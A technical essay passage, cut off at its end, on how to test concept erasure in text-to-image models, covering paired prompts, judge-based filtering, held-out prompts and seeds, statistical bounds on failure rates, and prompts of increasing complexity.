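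The experiments are broadly consistent with it. Averaged over five targets, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of images generated from direct prompts and kept more than 80% of its neighbours. With STEREO, the share of neighbours kept fell steadily as the estimated overlap rose, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

But the neighbours for "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so a developer who wants to remove dogs would want them to disappear too. STEREO's 2% could therefore be the right result, even though it was counted as damage. The problem is milder for "horse", whose neighbours include donkeys and zebras as well as mares, stallions and foals. Part of the measured conflict between removal and retention therefore comes from requiring a model to lose a category but keep its members.

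### What this means for an edited prompt

In an invented example, deleting the animal from the source prompt "A jockey riding a horse past the grandstand" gives "A jockey riding past the grandstand", which reads naturally, keeps the whole scene and contains no synonym for "horse". It is very close to the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to bring horses back. If 40 edited prompts behaved like theirs, the original model would draw a horse in about 151 of 200 images, and the edits would be trivial rewordings.

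A stricter instruction to the language model won't fully solve this. Banning the name, its synonyms and indirect references works when the rest of the scene is neutral. Here the jockey and the grandstand are indirect references, and removing them would destroy the scene that the pair was supposed to hold constant. For some combinations of target and scene, a pair can't both avoid indirect references to the target and keep the scene constant.

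Substitution may work better than deletion in such cases, because it gives the generator something else to draw in the same place. "A jockey riding a bicycle past the grandstand" puts a bicycle where the horse would be, though the original model may still add a horse in the background. A tester can also choose scenes that have little to do with the target, such as a horse beside a lighthouse. That makes the edit cleaner but the test easier, since it leaves out the settings where people would most often ask for horses and where an erased model is most likely to still draw them.

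If the original model still draws the target, a horse, from an edited prompt, that prompt can still be useful as an indirect one. The tester would remove it from the retention test and count how often the erased model draws a horse from it. The tester has to make this decision from the original model's images, which an image-based filter would also use to find the faulty pair. If the decision depended on the erased model's images, the tester could reclassify any prompt that gave an inconvenient result.

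## Checking the pairs against the images they produce

The prompt "A jockey riding past the grandstand" may still produce a horse, depending on the generator, so a tester has to check the images as well as the prompts. A pair can fail in two ways, which need separate checks. First, one prompt may fail on its own, because the source prompt doesn't produce the target concept or the edited prompt still does. Second, both prompts may work but produce such different scenes that comparing them also measures differences unrelated to the concept.

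Without such checks, a test can include prompts that measure nothing. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses prompts about cameras to see what a model retains after guns are erased. One of its five sample prompts for a camera describes a woman in a designer outfit and doesn't mention a camera. The same prompt appears among the paper's samples for nudity. Two of the paper's five sample prompts for a goldfish are identical.

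### Checking that a prompt produces its targets

*Mosaic*, from May 2026, checks every source prompt before using it. Its benchmark, CoME-Bench, measures whether an erasure method can remove two or three targets from the same image, so a prompt is useful only if the original model generates all of them together. The targets are ten characters, such as Mario and Pikachu, and ten objects, such as a wolf, a tank and a Louis Vuitton backpack.

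For each combination of targets, the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes a batch of prompts. Its instructions are to mix simple and complex scenes and to keep every target clearly visible from the front. The background must be neutral and not specific to any target, which should keep out scenes that evoke the target on their own. That rule doesn't always work. One published example puts a polar bear in a snowy forest clearing.

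The original model, FLUX.1-dev, draws three images of each prompt from different seeds. A vision-language model, also from the Qwen family, then looks at all three and marks the prompt on four criteria:

- Every target is clearly and correctly visible in every image.
- All the targets appear together in the same scene.
- The images match the scene and composition that the prompt describes.
- The targets and the scene stay consistent across the three seeds.

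The researchers reject a prompt after one failure. For each accepted prompt, a language model lists what should remain once the targets are gone, including backgrounds, objects, clothing and layout. It leaves out emotions and most actions, because a viewer must be able to see every item in a still image. If the list is empty, the researchers discard the prompt. They then generate replacements and repeat the process until they have 100 prompts for each pair of targets and 10 for each set of three, or have run it ten times.

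The loop kept 27,715 of 46,289 prompts, or 60%. The last column follows from the number of combinations and the number of prompts intended for each:

| Targets in the prompt | Prompts written | Prompts kept | Share kept | Shortfall from the intended number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character, one object | 12,285 | 9,975 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Two characters | 5,652 | 4,114 | 73% | 9% |
| Two objects | 5,489 | 3,101 | 56% | 31% |
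| Two characters, one object | 9,015 | 4,316 | 48% | 4% |
| One character, two objects | 9,037 | 4,297 | 48% | 5% |
| Three characters | 2,402 | 1,118 | 47% | 7% |
| Three objects | 2,409 | 794 | 33% | 34% |

Prompts with only objects did worst, possibly because the ten objects include a husky, a wolf and a fox, which a generator can blend together and a judge can confuse.

Requiring three successes out of three is stricter than Six-CD's rule of four out of five. If the judge makes no mistakes and the images are independent, a prompt that produces its targets 60% of the time has a 22% chance of passing, compared with 34% under Six-CD's rule. The stricter rule also rejects about half of the prompts that work 80% of the time.

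CoME-Bench has no edited prompts and relies on the list of remaining items instead. The language model compiles that list from the prompt's text, and nobody checks item by item that the original image generator drew everything on it. *Mosaic* reports the share of listed items that still appear after each erasure but not the share that appeared before, so a stone wall missing after erasure may have been missing from the original generator's image too.

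### Checking that an edited prompt leaves the target out

A tester could use the same loop for edited prompts by reversing its main criterion, so that a prompt passes only if the target is absent from all its images. Three images would be too few, because an edited prompt that still produces the target in 30% of images would have a 34% chance of passing (0.7³).

If an edited prompt passes only when the detector finds the concept in none of its ten images, just 3% of prompts with a 30% detection rate would pass, but many good edits would also be rejected. In the invented example of 40 pairs, the detector found the concept in 6% of images from edited prompts, and a prompt with that rate has only a 54% chance of producing ten clean images. Allowing one detection in ten works better, keeping 88% of prompts with a 6% rate and 15% of those with a 30% rate.

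### Caption pairs and image pairs in InstructPix2Pix

Checking each prompt separately can't show whether the two prompts in a pair produce the same scene. One way to measure this comes from image editing. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained a model to change a picture according to a written instruction. They needed many examples of a picture before and after an edit, so they made their pairs to train the editor, not to erase a concept or test whether it had been removed.

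InstructPix2Pix fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 handwritten edits. GPT-3 then wrote 454,445 more, starting from captions in the LAION collection. Each edit has an original caption, an instruction and a new caption. For "photograph of a girl riding a horse", the instruction is "have her ride a dragon", and the new caption replaces the horse with a dragon. One handwritten edit turns "painting-of-forest-and-pond" into "painting-of-forest", a deletion of the kind an erasure test might use.

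Brooks and colleagues point out that nearly identical captions, such as "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat", can produce very different cats. They therefore started both images from the same noise and used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses some of the first image's attention weights while generating the second. These weights help determine where things go in the picture, so reusing them for more of the sampling steps makes the two layouts more similar.

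The best amount of sharing depends on the edit, since replacing a horse with a dragon needs less sharing than changing a cat's colour. The researchers couldn't predict the best amount from the captions, so they generated 100 image pairs for each caption pair, varying the sharing randomly from 10% to 90% of the steps. They kept only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.75 between the two images, at least 0.2 between each image and its caption, and a CLIP directional similarity of at least 0.2. From these, they selected up to four with the highest directional similarity.

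### How directional similarity works

Directional similarity compares the change in the images with the change in the captions:

directional similarity = cos( I(after) − I(before), T(edited) − T(source) )

I and T are the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for an image and a text. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, regardless of their size.

To see what this does to a trivial rewording, split each change into two parts. Let *r* be the direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to losing the target, with length 1. Then

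change in the images = *a*·*r* + *n*
change in the captions = *b*·*r* + *m*

where *a* and *b* measure how much of the target has gone, *n* is every other difference between the images, and *m* is every other difference between the captions. If *n* and *m* are unrelated to each other and to *r*, the formula becomes

directional similarity = [ *a* / √(*a*² + ‖*n*‖²) ] · [ *b* / √(*b*² + ‖*m*‖²) ]

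The first factor depends only on the images and the second only on the captions. With a trivial rewording, the target is still in the second image, so *a* is close to zero and so is the score, however thoroughly the words have changed. These invented values use the same caption change throughout, with *b* = 4 and ‖*m*‖ = 3, which makes the second factor 0.8:

| What happens in the images | *a* | ‖*n*‖ | Directional similarity |
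|---|---|---|---|
| Target goes, scene stays | 3 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Target stays (trivial rewording) | 0.3 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Target goes, scene changes | 3 | 15 | 0.16 |

A threshold of 0.2 would reject both faulty pairs, but the tester couldn't tell from the score alone which fault each one had. The tester could find out with a detector, which finds the target in the second image of the trivial pair but not in the second image of the other pair.

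High scores can mislead as well. One of GPT-3's edits turns "Kate Hudson arriving at the Golden Globes 2015" into a caption about a zombie Kate Hudson. If the picture gains a zombie's face, the images have changed in the same way as the captions, and the pair should score well. The pair is a good example for an editing model, but a trivial rewording for a test of whether a generator has forgotten Kate Hudson. In the formula, *n* and *m* are no longer unrelated, since both contain the zombie. Directional similarity measures whether the images changed with the captions, so a tester still has to check that the edit removed the target.

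The wording of the captions also affects the score. *Instruct-CLIP* (2025) criticizes directional similarity because it needs two prompts for every image pair, which a paired test already has, and because long prompts add irrelevant information to the text embeddings. In the formula, that information increases *m* and lowers the score of a good edit.

A tester with 40 pairs for one target could average their caption changes. Accidents of wording would mostly cancel out, leaving the removal of the target, which all 40 pairs share. *Visual Instruction Inversion* (2023) describes an earlier method that used similar averaging. GPT-3 wrote a set of sentences for each side of an edit, such as "cat" and "dog", and the average difference between the two sets served as the text direction.

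A test should average over all the seeds rather than keep only the best images, because it has to measure what the prompts usually produce. Brooks and colleagues could keep four image pairs out of 100 because they wanted good training examples. The best of 100 pairs can also score well by chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for CLIP, the cosine between two unrelated random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04, and the highest of 100 such cosines would be about 0.09. Real CLIP embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which widens the spread. If the typical difference were 0.08, the highest of 100 would reach 0.2, and a trivial rewording could pass the filter.

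### Editing the image instead of the prompt

Researchers who need image pairs for training can avoid much of the problem by making the second image from the first. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) wanted closely matched pairs because a model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could also lose the ability to generate women and forests. A second picture with the same woman and forest, but without the nudity, shows what to keep. They first tried replacing the unsafe words in the prompt, but this often changed unrelated parts of the picture.

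They switched to SDEdit, which adds noise to a finished image and then removes the noise. The noise hides fine detail but leaves the broad layout, so the new image has a similar composition. While removing the noise, they steer the generator away from the unsafe concept and, where possible, towards a safe one such as "dressed". They then train the model to favour the safe image in each pair.

In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026), Patel, Fang and colleagues use the same kind of pair in their method, CePU, for generators that need only a few sampling steps. To erase Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt, they had ChatGPT write 64 training prompts for each, such as "Candid photo of Angelina Jolie laughing outdoors, soft light, natural look." The edited prompt replaces her name with "a woman." The original model generates an image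 from the source prompt, then SDEdit adds noise to that image at 60% strength and regenerates it using the edited prompt. The second image therefore depends on both the edited prompt and the first image.

The 800 prompt pairs for nudity came from an earlier study, in which the edited prompt drops a word such as "naked". The paper's published examples contain two apparent errors. One illustrated pair has "naked" in both prompts, and one table row pairs a person walking in a city street with a person reading on a rooftop. These may be only layout errors. If they were also in the training data, comparing the two prompts in each pair would have caught them before anyone generated an image.

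CePU doesn't make edited images for objects. Patel and colleagues argue that objects lack a standard counterpart, whereas "a woman" can stand in for Angelina Jolie. For objects, they drop the preferred image and train the model only to move away from pictures of the target, while separately preserving its ability to generate other objects. Choosing an anchor for an object therefore remains a problem when the pairs consist of images.

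### Restoring every pixel outside a mask

SDEdit preserves the scene only roughly. In VisualErase, also from October 2026, Xiang and colleagues wanted the training images to match exactly wherever the target wasn't involved. They describe this as a stronger requirement than producing an image that fits a prompt without the concept. For a target that occupies part of the picture, they combine two images:

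final image = Ω · edited image + (1 − Ω) · source image

The mask Ω is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere, with values in between along a blended edge. Every pixel where Ω is 0 comes unchanged from the source image.

To erase Taylor Swift, the researchers used a celebrity detector to find her face in each of 50 source images. They then used a local image generator to draw a non-famous face over it, guided by maps of the original's edges and depth. They made six versions of each image, 300 in all. Swift was not among the detector's top 20 guesses for any of them, and no pixel outside the mask changed, as the formula guarantees. The researchers kept the version of each image that looked most natural and fitted the scene best.

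They also tried a commercial GPT-based image service in September 2026. Its output check blocked their first request to replace Swift's face, and its input check blocked a reworded request. They therefore generated their four comparison images, in which poses and objects moved, from scene descriptions alone.

Exact restoration works only for a target with clear edges. A style such as Van Gogh's covers the whole canvas, so the researchers redraw the entire image and rely on the edge and depth maps to preserve its content. A target can also affect its surroundings. When Brooks and colleagues' editor added boats to a photograph of a lake, it also added ripples in the water. Removing those boats with a tight mask would leave the ripples. A face causes less trouble, although the instructions for Swift's replacement specify the same hairstyle, which might still suggest her.

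It isn't clear how much exact matching helps training. VisualErase removed its targets very effectively, but the researchers varied the training objective and the choice of weights, not how closely the pairs matched. Patel and colleagues varied the strength of the SDEdit step when erasing nudity, and the change made only a marginal difference to removal or retention. Loosely matched pairs may therefore be good enough, at least for erasing nudity.

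Neither technique can hold the scene constant in a test, because the erased model has to generate its own image. *Mosaic*'s results show how much that image can change even when the target remains. On prompts with two characters, it compares each erased model's images with the original model's using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. One method, EraseAnything, succeeded at removal only 4% of the time, yet its images scored just 0.38. *Mosaic*'s own method succeeded 55% of the time and scored 0.37. Most of the structural difference must therefore have come from something other than removing the characters.

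### What filtering costs

A set of filtered prompts is reliable only for the generator used to filter it. *Mosaic* shows a prompt with SpongeBob, Mario and a wolf. FLUX.1-dev draws all three, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL have trouble combining them. If a developer used that prompt to test an erased version of an older model, Mario might be missing for reasons unrelated to the erasure. Six-CD's nudity prompts had the same problem on Stable Diffusion 3. Edited prompts can have the opposite problem, since a newer generator may draw a target that an older one left out. Both prompts need rechecking whenever the original model changes.

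Filtering also builds the judge's mistakes into the test. If a judge tends to miss small or partly hidden characters, it will reject the prompts that produce them, and the test will contain only large, obvious ones. A second judge could reveal this, but *Mosaic* uses Qwen models to write the prompts, check them and score the erased images, so the same mistakes may recur at each stage. *Mosaic* also instructs the scoring judge to mark a target as absent if it is ambiguous, only partly visible or weakly suggested, so a half-erased Mario could count as a successful erasure.

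Xiang and colleagues face a similar risk in making their training pairs. They use the same celebrity detector to find Swift's face, confirm that the new face isn't hers and later score the erased model. During scoring, it identified Swift in eight images produced by three of the attacks, but the researchers say none of them looks like her. If the detector missed a recognisable Swift face when checking a training pair, the model could learn to imitate an image of her. For nudity, they make the clothing masks from NudeNet's detections, so any exposed skin that NudeNet misses may stay uncovered.

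The most serious drawback of this check is that it removes difficult cases. *Mosaic*'s set of two-object prompts is 31% smaller than intended, even after up to ten rounds, while the set with one character and one object is almost complete. Most of the missing prompts probably describe combinations that are hard for the generator, so an average over the remaining prompts gives those combinations less weight.

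InstructPix2Pix's filter has a different bias. It requires the two images to have a CLIP similarity of at least 0.75, which favours edits that change little. Removing a golf ball from a lawn would pass easily, but removing a painter's style from a whole canvas might not. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between similarity to the original image and the strength of the edit. A tester using one threshold for every target would lose more pairs for styles and large subjects than for small objects.

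Filtering the edited prompts can also make an erasure look more successful than it is. Suppose that 10 of 40 pairs have scenes that evoke the target, as a racetrack evokes a horse. Suppose also that the erased model still draws the target in 30% of images from the source prompts in those 10 pairs but in only 3% from the source prompts in the other 30, or about 10% overall. The original model would probably draw the target from the 10 edited prompts too, so a filter would reject those pairs, and the reported figure would fall to 3% even though the erased model hadn't changed.

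The tester can avoid this by dropping only the ten edited prompts and still counting leaks from their source prompts.

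## Testing on prompts kept out of the erasure

Even a set of pairs that passes every image check can give a misleading score if the developer used the same prompts for the erasure. Concept Ablation's results for memorised images had this weakness, because the test used captions that the model had trained on. Developers usually avoid this by keeping some prompts back for testing. TILDE, an erasure method from July 2026, does this, as did LACU, from the same group.

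### How TILDE works and gets its prompts

TILDE uses neither an edited prompt nor an anchor. Instead, George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, define what the erased model should draw by reweighting what the original model draws:

p(*x* | prompt) ∝ p₀(*x* | prompt) · exp(−E(*x*))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of drawing image *x*, and E(*x*) is a penalty that is zero while the image's CLIP similarity to the target's name stays below a threshold and rises steeply above it. Suppose that, for one prompt, the original model draws Pikachu in 80% of images, an empty forest in 15% and a rabbit in 5% (invented figures). If the penalty removes Pikachu completely, the forest should rise to 75% and the rabbit to 25%, keeping their three-to-one ratio.

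The formula covers every prompt, but the basic training uses only a few dozen, all naming the target. Training runs for 1,000 batches of four prompts, so each prompt in a set of 50 would come up about 80 times. Testing whether the change has spread beyond that set requires other prompts.

GPT-4o-mini writes the prompts. As in LACU, each should have 4 to 10 everyday words and show the target clearly. Each should also use the present tense and at most one adjective. If a word has several meanings, the prompt should use the physical one, so "apple" means the fruit and not the company. The prompts should vary in setting, time of day, weather, activity and distance, and none should be near-duplicates.

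For Van Gogh's style and for Pikachu, the appendix lists 50 training prompts, 50 different test prompts and 200 prompts for testing retention. The retention prompts for Van Gogh describe landscapes, portraits, animals and objects in other styles. Those for Pikachu are for other characters and general objects.

Developers can also add retention prompts to the training. GPT-4o-mini first lists about 50 concepts related to the target, leaving out its synonyms, subtypes and parts, so the list for "dog" could not include "labrador". After the developers narrow the list, the model writes ten short scenes for each remaining concept without naming the target. In a trial on Pikachu, adding these prompts raised retention of related concepts from 0.76 to 0.84 and left unlearning at 0.99.

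### Results on the held-out prompts

George and colleagues use the same three measures as LACU, and the same vision-language judge. These are the results for the two targets with listed prompt sets:

| Method | Pikachu: unlearning | Pikachu: related retention | Pikachu: general retention | Van Gogh: unlearning | Van Gogh: related retention | Van Gogh: general retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
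| TILDE | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| UCE | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| MACE | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TILDE did well on both targets, but Concept Ablation, from 2023, came close to it on Pikachu and kept slightly more of the styles related to Van Gogh's.

The paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of prompts, so it isn't certain how many were used for these scores. The main text describes smaller sets, with 30 training prompts and 20 test prompts per concept, and eight images per test prompt. The scores probably come from these smaller sets, because eight images for each of 20 prompts across about 60 concepts would make 9,600 images, close to the 10,000 that George and colleagues report per model.

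On that reading, each target had 160 test images, and the gap between TILDE and Concept Ablation on Pikachu is about five images. TILDE's 0.95 for Van Gogh means that the judge found the style in about eight images. Each prompt supplies eight images, so the score could come from one prompt that produced the style every time or from eight prompts that each produced it once. A developer would want to know which, since the first case points to a problem with one scene and the second to a weak erasure overall.

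The published tables do not include an unlearning score for the training prompts, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect was lost on new prompts.

Holding prompts back doesn't protect against mistakes elsewhere in the evaluation. One variant of ESD has an unlearning score of 1.00 for Pikachu but zeros for both kinds of retention and for every CLIP score. Even the most damaged models in the comparison had CLIP scores of about 17, so these zeros look more like a failed run than an erasure. The variant's published averages for characters still include them.

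### New wording is not a new scene

The published examples of Pikachu prompts include "pikachu", "a picture of pikachu" and "pikachu in a forest". The first is shorter than the four-word minimum, and neither of the first two describes a scene. If "a picture of pikachu" were in the training set and "pikachu" in the test set, no identical prompt would appear in both, but the test would still repeat a request from training. The same would be true of "pikachu in a forest" and "pikachu among tall trees".

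Such overlaps are likely when prompts are this short. Telling the language model to avoid near-duplicates helps only if all its earlier prompts are in its context while it writes new ones.

TILDE's split gives good evidence that the erased model didn't just learn to avoid the target for a few dozen exact prompts, but much weaker evidence that the erasure carries over to new settings and actions. The test prompts also name the target, so a model that had learned to react only to the word "Pikachu" could pass in any scene.

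### Splitting by scene

The simplest way to get held-out scenes is to divide the settings and actions before anyone writes a prompt. A tester could list ten settings and ten actions, then assign five of each to training and the rest to testing. The language model would write the training prompts from the 25 combinations of training settings and actions, and the test prompts from the 25 combinations of test settings and actions. The other 50 combinations pair a training setting with a test action, or a test setting with a training action. The tester can leave these out or report them separately.

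If the prompts already exist, the tester can delete the target's name from each one and group the prompts whose remaining text describes the same setting and action. Each group then goes entirely to training or entirely to testing. "Pikachu" and "a picture of pikachu" would share a group because neither describes a scene once the name is deleted.

Researchers in other fields also keep related prompts together when they split their data. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors with misleading questions, groups all variants of a question into one family and keeps each family on one side of the split. In each subject area, it uses 18 families to adjust the test and 42 for the reported results.

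*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, has a simple measure of what goes wrong without such groups:

leakage rate = (test items with a member of their group in training) / (all test items)

Its own split by group has a leakage rate of 0, while a random split of the same images would have a rate of 0.75. Leakage can be worse for prompts. If 100 prompts describe 20 scenes in five wordings each, and a random half goes to training, about 94% of the test prompts will describe a scene that is also in the training set.

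Both prompts of a pair also have to go in the same set, either training or test. Concept Ablation and LACU train on both, so a retention test that includes the edited prompt from a training pair reuses training data, even if it leaves out the source prompt.

Splitting a pair between the training and test sets leaks information, which can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. Test accuracy was 0.244, worse than guessing, when a random split separated the partners, and 0.56 when they stayed together.

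Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to separate the test prompts from those used in the erasure. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) sorts purchases into categories from their descriptions. Letting identical descriptions appear in both the training and test sets overstated the accuracy of its word-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. Keeping identical descriptions in the same set removed that inflation, but near-duplicates and shared brand names still appeared in both sets.

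Text embeddings can help find near-duplicates, but they work better as a check than as the only basis for the split. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) compared five ways of dividing concepts for a test of attribute prediction. Matching concepts by embedding similarity reduced leakage only slightly, clustering the embeddings did better, and splitting by the dataset's category labels removed nearly all the leakage. For prompts, this suggests sorting by setting and action first, then using embeddings to find the closest matches between the training and test sets and reading those matches. The tester should delete the target's name before computing the embeddings, because a name shared by all the prompts makes their embeddings more similar.

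### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the erased model passes every held-out prompt. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 independent prompts, 0.05^(1/50) is 0.942, so the bound is 5.8%. But if the 50 prompts are rewordings of 10 scenes, and all the wordings of a scene succeed or fail together, there are only 10 independent results. Then 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, and the bound is about 26%.

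| Independent results, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For TILDE's score of 1.00 on Pikachu, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.9% if the 160 images are counted as independent, but 13.9% if the 20 prompts are. Two other tables in the paper list the same score as 0.99, which could mean a single detection. In that case, one of the 20 prompts would have failed, and the bound based on prompts would rise to 21.6%.

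Real prompts usually fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 50 prompts in groups of five, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 36 effective prompts and a bound of 8%. A correlation of 0.5 leaves about 17 and a bound of 16%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the exact formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

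A perfect score makes the correlation impossible to estimate, because there are no failures to compare. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, don't help either, since identical scores give a standard error of zero. A tester could estimate the correlation from another erased model that sometimes fails or, more cautiously, count each scene once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, similarly counts a prompt, its paraphrases and everything generated from them as one unit.

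The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of prompt sets no limit on failures with another kind unless there is reason to think the two behave alike. Testing fifty short sentences that name Pikachu therefore doesn't show whether he still appears in response to descriptions that don't name him, or to the longer prompts used in tests of graded complexity. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) conclude in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the success rate of attacks on a finite set of prompts gives no reliable upper bound on how often the concept can still return.

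### Ten prompts against one in I-CARE

In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (September 2026) found that one prompt gives nearly the same answer as many when measuring side effects, meaning the damage that erasing one concept does to others the model should keep. If one prompt were enough for every test, all this care over prompts would be wasted. In their main experiments, they erase each of 100 concepts separately and generate images of all 100 after each erasure, using one prompt and four seeds per concept.

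To check whether one prompt was enough, the researchers tested ten kinds of place, including a football field, a rainforest, an abbey and a pharmacy. They erased each one separately, then generated images of all ten using ten prompts and the same four seeds. The prompts asked for the place from the air, at night, in heavy rain, in snow and so on. They measured damage by the change in CLIP score.

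The damage was about the same with ten prompts as with one. When the football field was the target, the same concepts were damaged most in both versions. Benitez Pereira and colleagues take this as support for using a single prompt, but they didn't run a statistical test on the two versions because the sample was small.

They also found an exception when their erasure replaced the football field with the moon. Under most prompts, basketball courts began to look like the moon too, but the prompt for a court crowded with people still gave normal sports venues. They suggest that this may be because a moon can't be crowded, and they present the exception as a single case.

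The comparison measured damage to the nine other places, not whether the erased one was gone. The exception suggests that removal could depend more on the prompt than damage did. If a crowd in the prompt stops the moon from taking over a basketball court, it might also stop the moon from replacing the football field, which would then leak through. Wording did affect removal in EMMA, where MACE left objects in a far larger share of the images made from long descriptions than of those made from names.

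The ten prompts were also fairly similar. They differed in viewpoint, light, weather or number of people, but not in what was happening in the place or what other objects were there. One prompt may be enough to find out which neighbouring concepts the erasure damages most on average, but the experiment gives little reason to test removal with only one.

The concepts included in training mattered much more than the prompts. In another small experiment, Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased the football field three times with the same method, changing only the images used to preserve other concepts. The CLIP score for an indoor basketball court fell by 12.4 points with the standard images, 15.5 with images that included no sports venues, and 0.1 with images of only sports venues.

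A model can therefore score much higher on a retention test if the tested concepts also appeared in the training, even when every test prompt is new. This may have contributed to TILDE's rise from 0.76 to 0.84, because GPT-4o-mini suggested related concepts for both the training and the test, and the two lists may overlap. To measure the effect on related concepts that the training did not protect, a tester has to hold out whole concepts as well as prompts.

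### Holding out seeds

The same prompt can pass with one seed and fail with another. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested this in September 2026 with 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD. They first drew one image from each prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 images with different seeds. They also took the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed and measured how often nudity returned with other seeds:

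| Method | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures with new seeds, among prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |

For Forget-Me-Not, which removed very little nudity, the last figure was 55%. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that tests with a fixed seed create an illusion of safety. One clean image indeed doesn't show that a prompt is safe, but testing with one seed didn't understate the overall failure rate, which was slightly lower with 20 seeds for all four methods in the table.

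These figures also give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between failures in two images from the same prompt. If the overall failure rate is *p*, the failure rate after one clean image is *p*(1 − ρ). For ESD, the rate is 7% after one clean image and 12.8% overall, which implies a correlation of about 0.45. By Kaur's formula, eight images from one prompt would then be worth about two independent ones. For EAP, the correlation is only about 0.12, and eight images would be worth about four. How much a tester gains by adding scenes instead of seeds therefore depends on the erasure method.

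Komaei Koma and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, their method generates images from 20 random grids of noise, scores them for nudity with a classifier, and updates the model using only the four highest-scoring ones. This reduced the figures in the last column to 2% for ESD, 0.5% for ACE, 6% for Receler and 10% for EAP. Training used NudeNet as the classifier, and the test used Open-NSFW2. Like the test prompts, the test classifier needs to be kept out of training, because a model can learn to pass a particular classifier's checks without losing the concept.

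Training normally draws fresh noise at every step, so almost any test seed will be new to the model. Seeds are more likely to be reused in the decisions people make around the training. If a developer compares several erased models on seeds 1 to 5 and picks the best, that model may have scored highest partly by luck on those seeds, so the reported score should come from other seeds.

The number of new seeds a tester needs depends on the claim. Using one new seed for each of many held-out scenes is the most efficient way to estimate the overall failure rate. Calling a particular prompt safe takes many more seeds for that prompt. Even after 20 images without the target, the upper bound on how often the prompt still produces it is 13.9%.

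## Testing on scenes of increasing complexity

Many erasure methods use little more than the target's name. ESD, for example, can train a model to avoid churches using just the word "church", but someone who wants a picture of a church will often also describe a street, the weather and a few people. If the erasure depends on the name alone, it could weaken as the rest of the prompt gets longer. Testers can check this by sorting the prompts by how much they describe and reporting results for each group separately.

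### Five levels in *Unlearn in Context*

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, did this for celebrities, objects and the video-game character Mario. These are examples of their test prompts, shortened in places:

| Level | Henry Cavill | Cassette player | Mario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the name alone | "Image of Cassette Player" | "A photo of Mario" |
| 1 | gesturing | on a stage floor during band practice | fighting |
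| 2 | walking with a man | close-up side view | eating a cape |
| 3 | listening to a man beside a bookshelf | on a wooden desk, mid-range view | jumping a pipe with Princess Peach |
| 4 | jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt | on a low table in front of a sofa, long-range view | a description that never names him |

Only the celebrity prompts become steadily more complex. For objects, levels 2 to 4 mainly move the camera back, and a close-up of a cassette player is arguably a simpler scene than a cassette player on a stage. The level 4 prompt for Mario describes him indirectly, as a stocky Italian plumber in a red hat, and the researchers ran it with 200 seeds.

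They used these prompts to compare the usual way of training an erased model, on the target's name alone, with their own method, which trains on pairs of prompts. A language model such as GPT-4o or GPT-5 writes about 20 contexts per target, and each context appears once with the target and once with the anchor. For example, "Henry Cavill waving" is paired with a prompt that has the anchor waving instead. As in LACU, the model being trained learns to respond to the target prompt as the original model responds to the anchor prompt. They used the pairs only for training, and the test prompts have no edited versions.

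For objects, the main measure is the top-five erasure success rate:

ESR-5 = (images without the target in the classifier's top five predictions) / (all images from prompts that name the target)

Using only the classifier's top prediction would be misleading. It ranked "cassette player" first in 12% of the images that the original model was supposed to make of one, so that model would have had an erasure score of 88% before anything was erased. With the top five predictions, its score was 6.8%.

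### Where varied training helped

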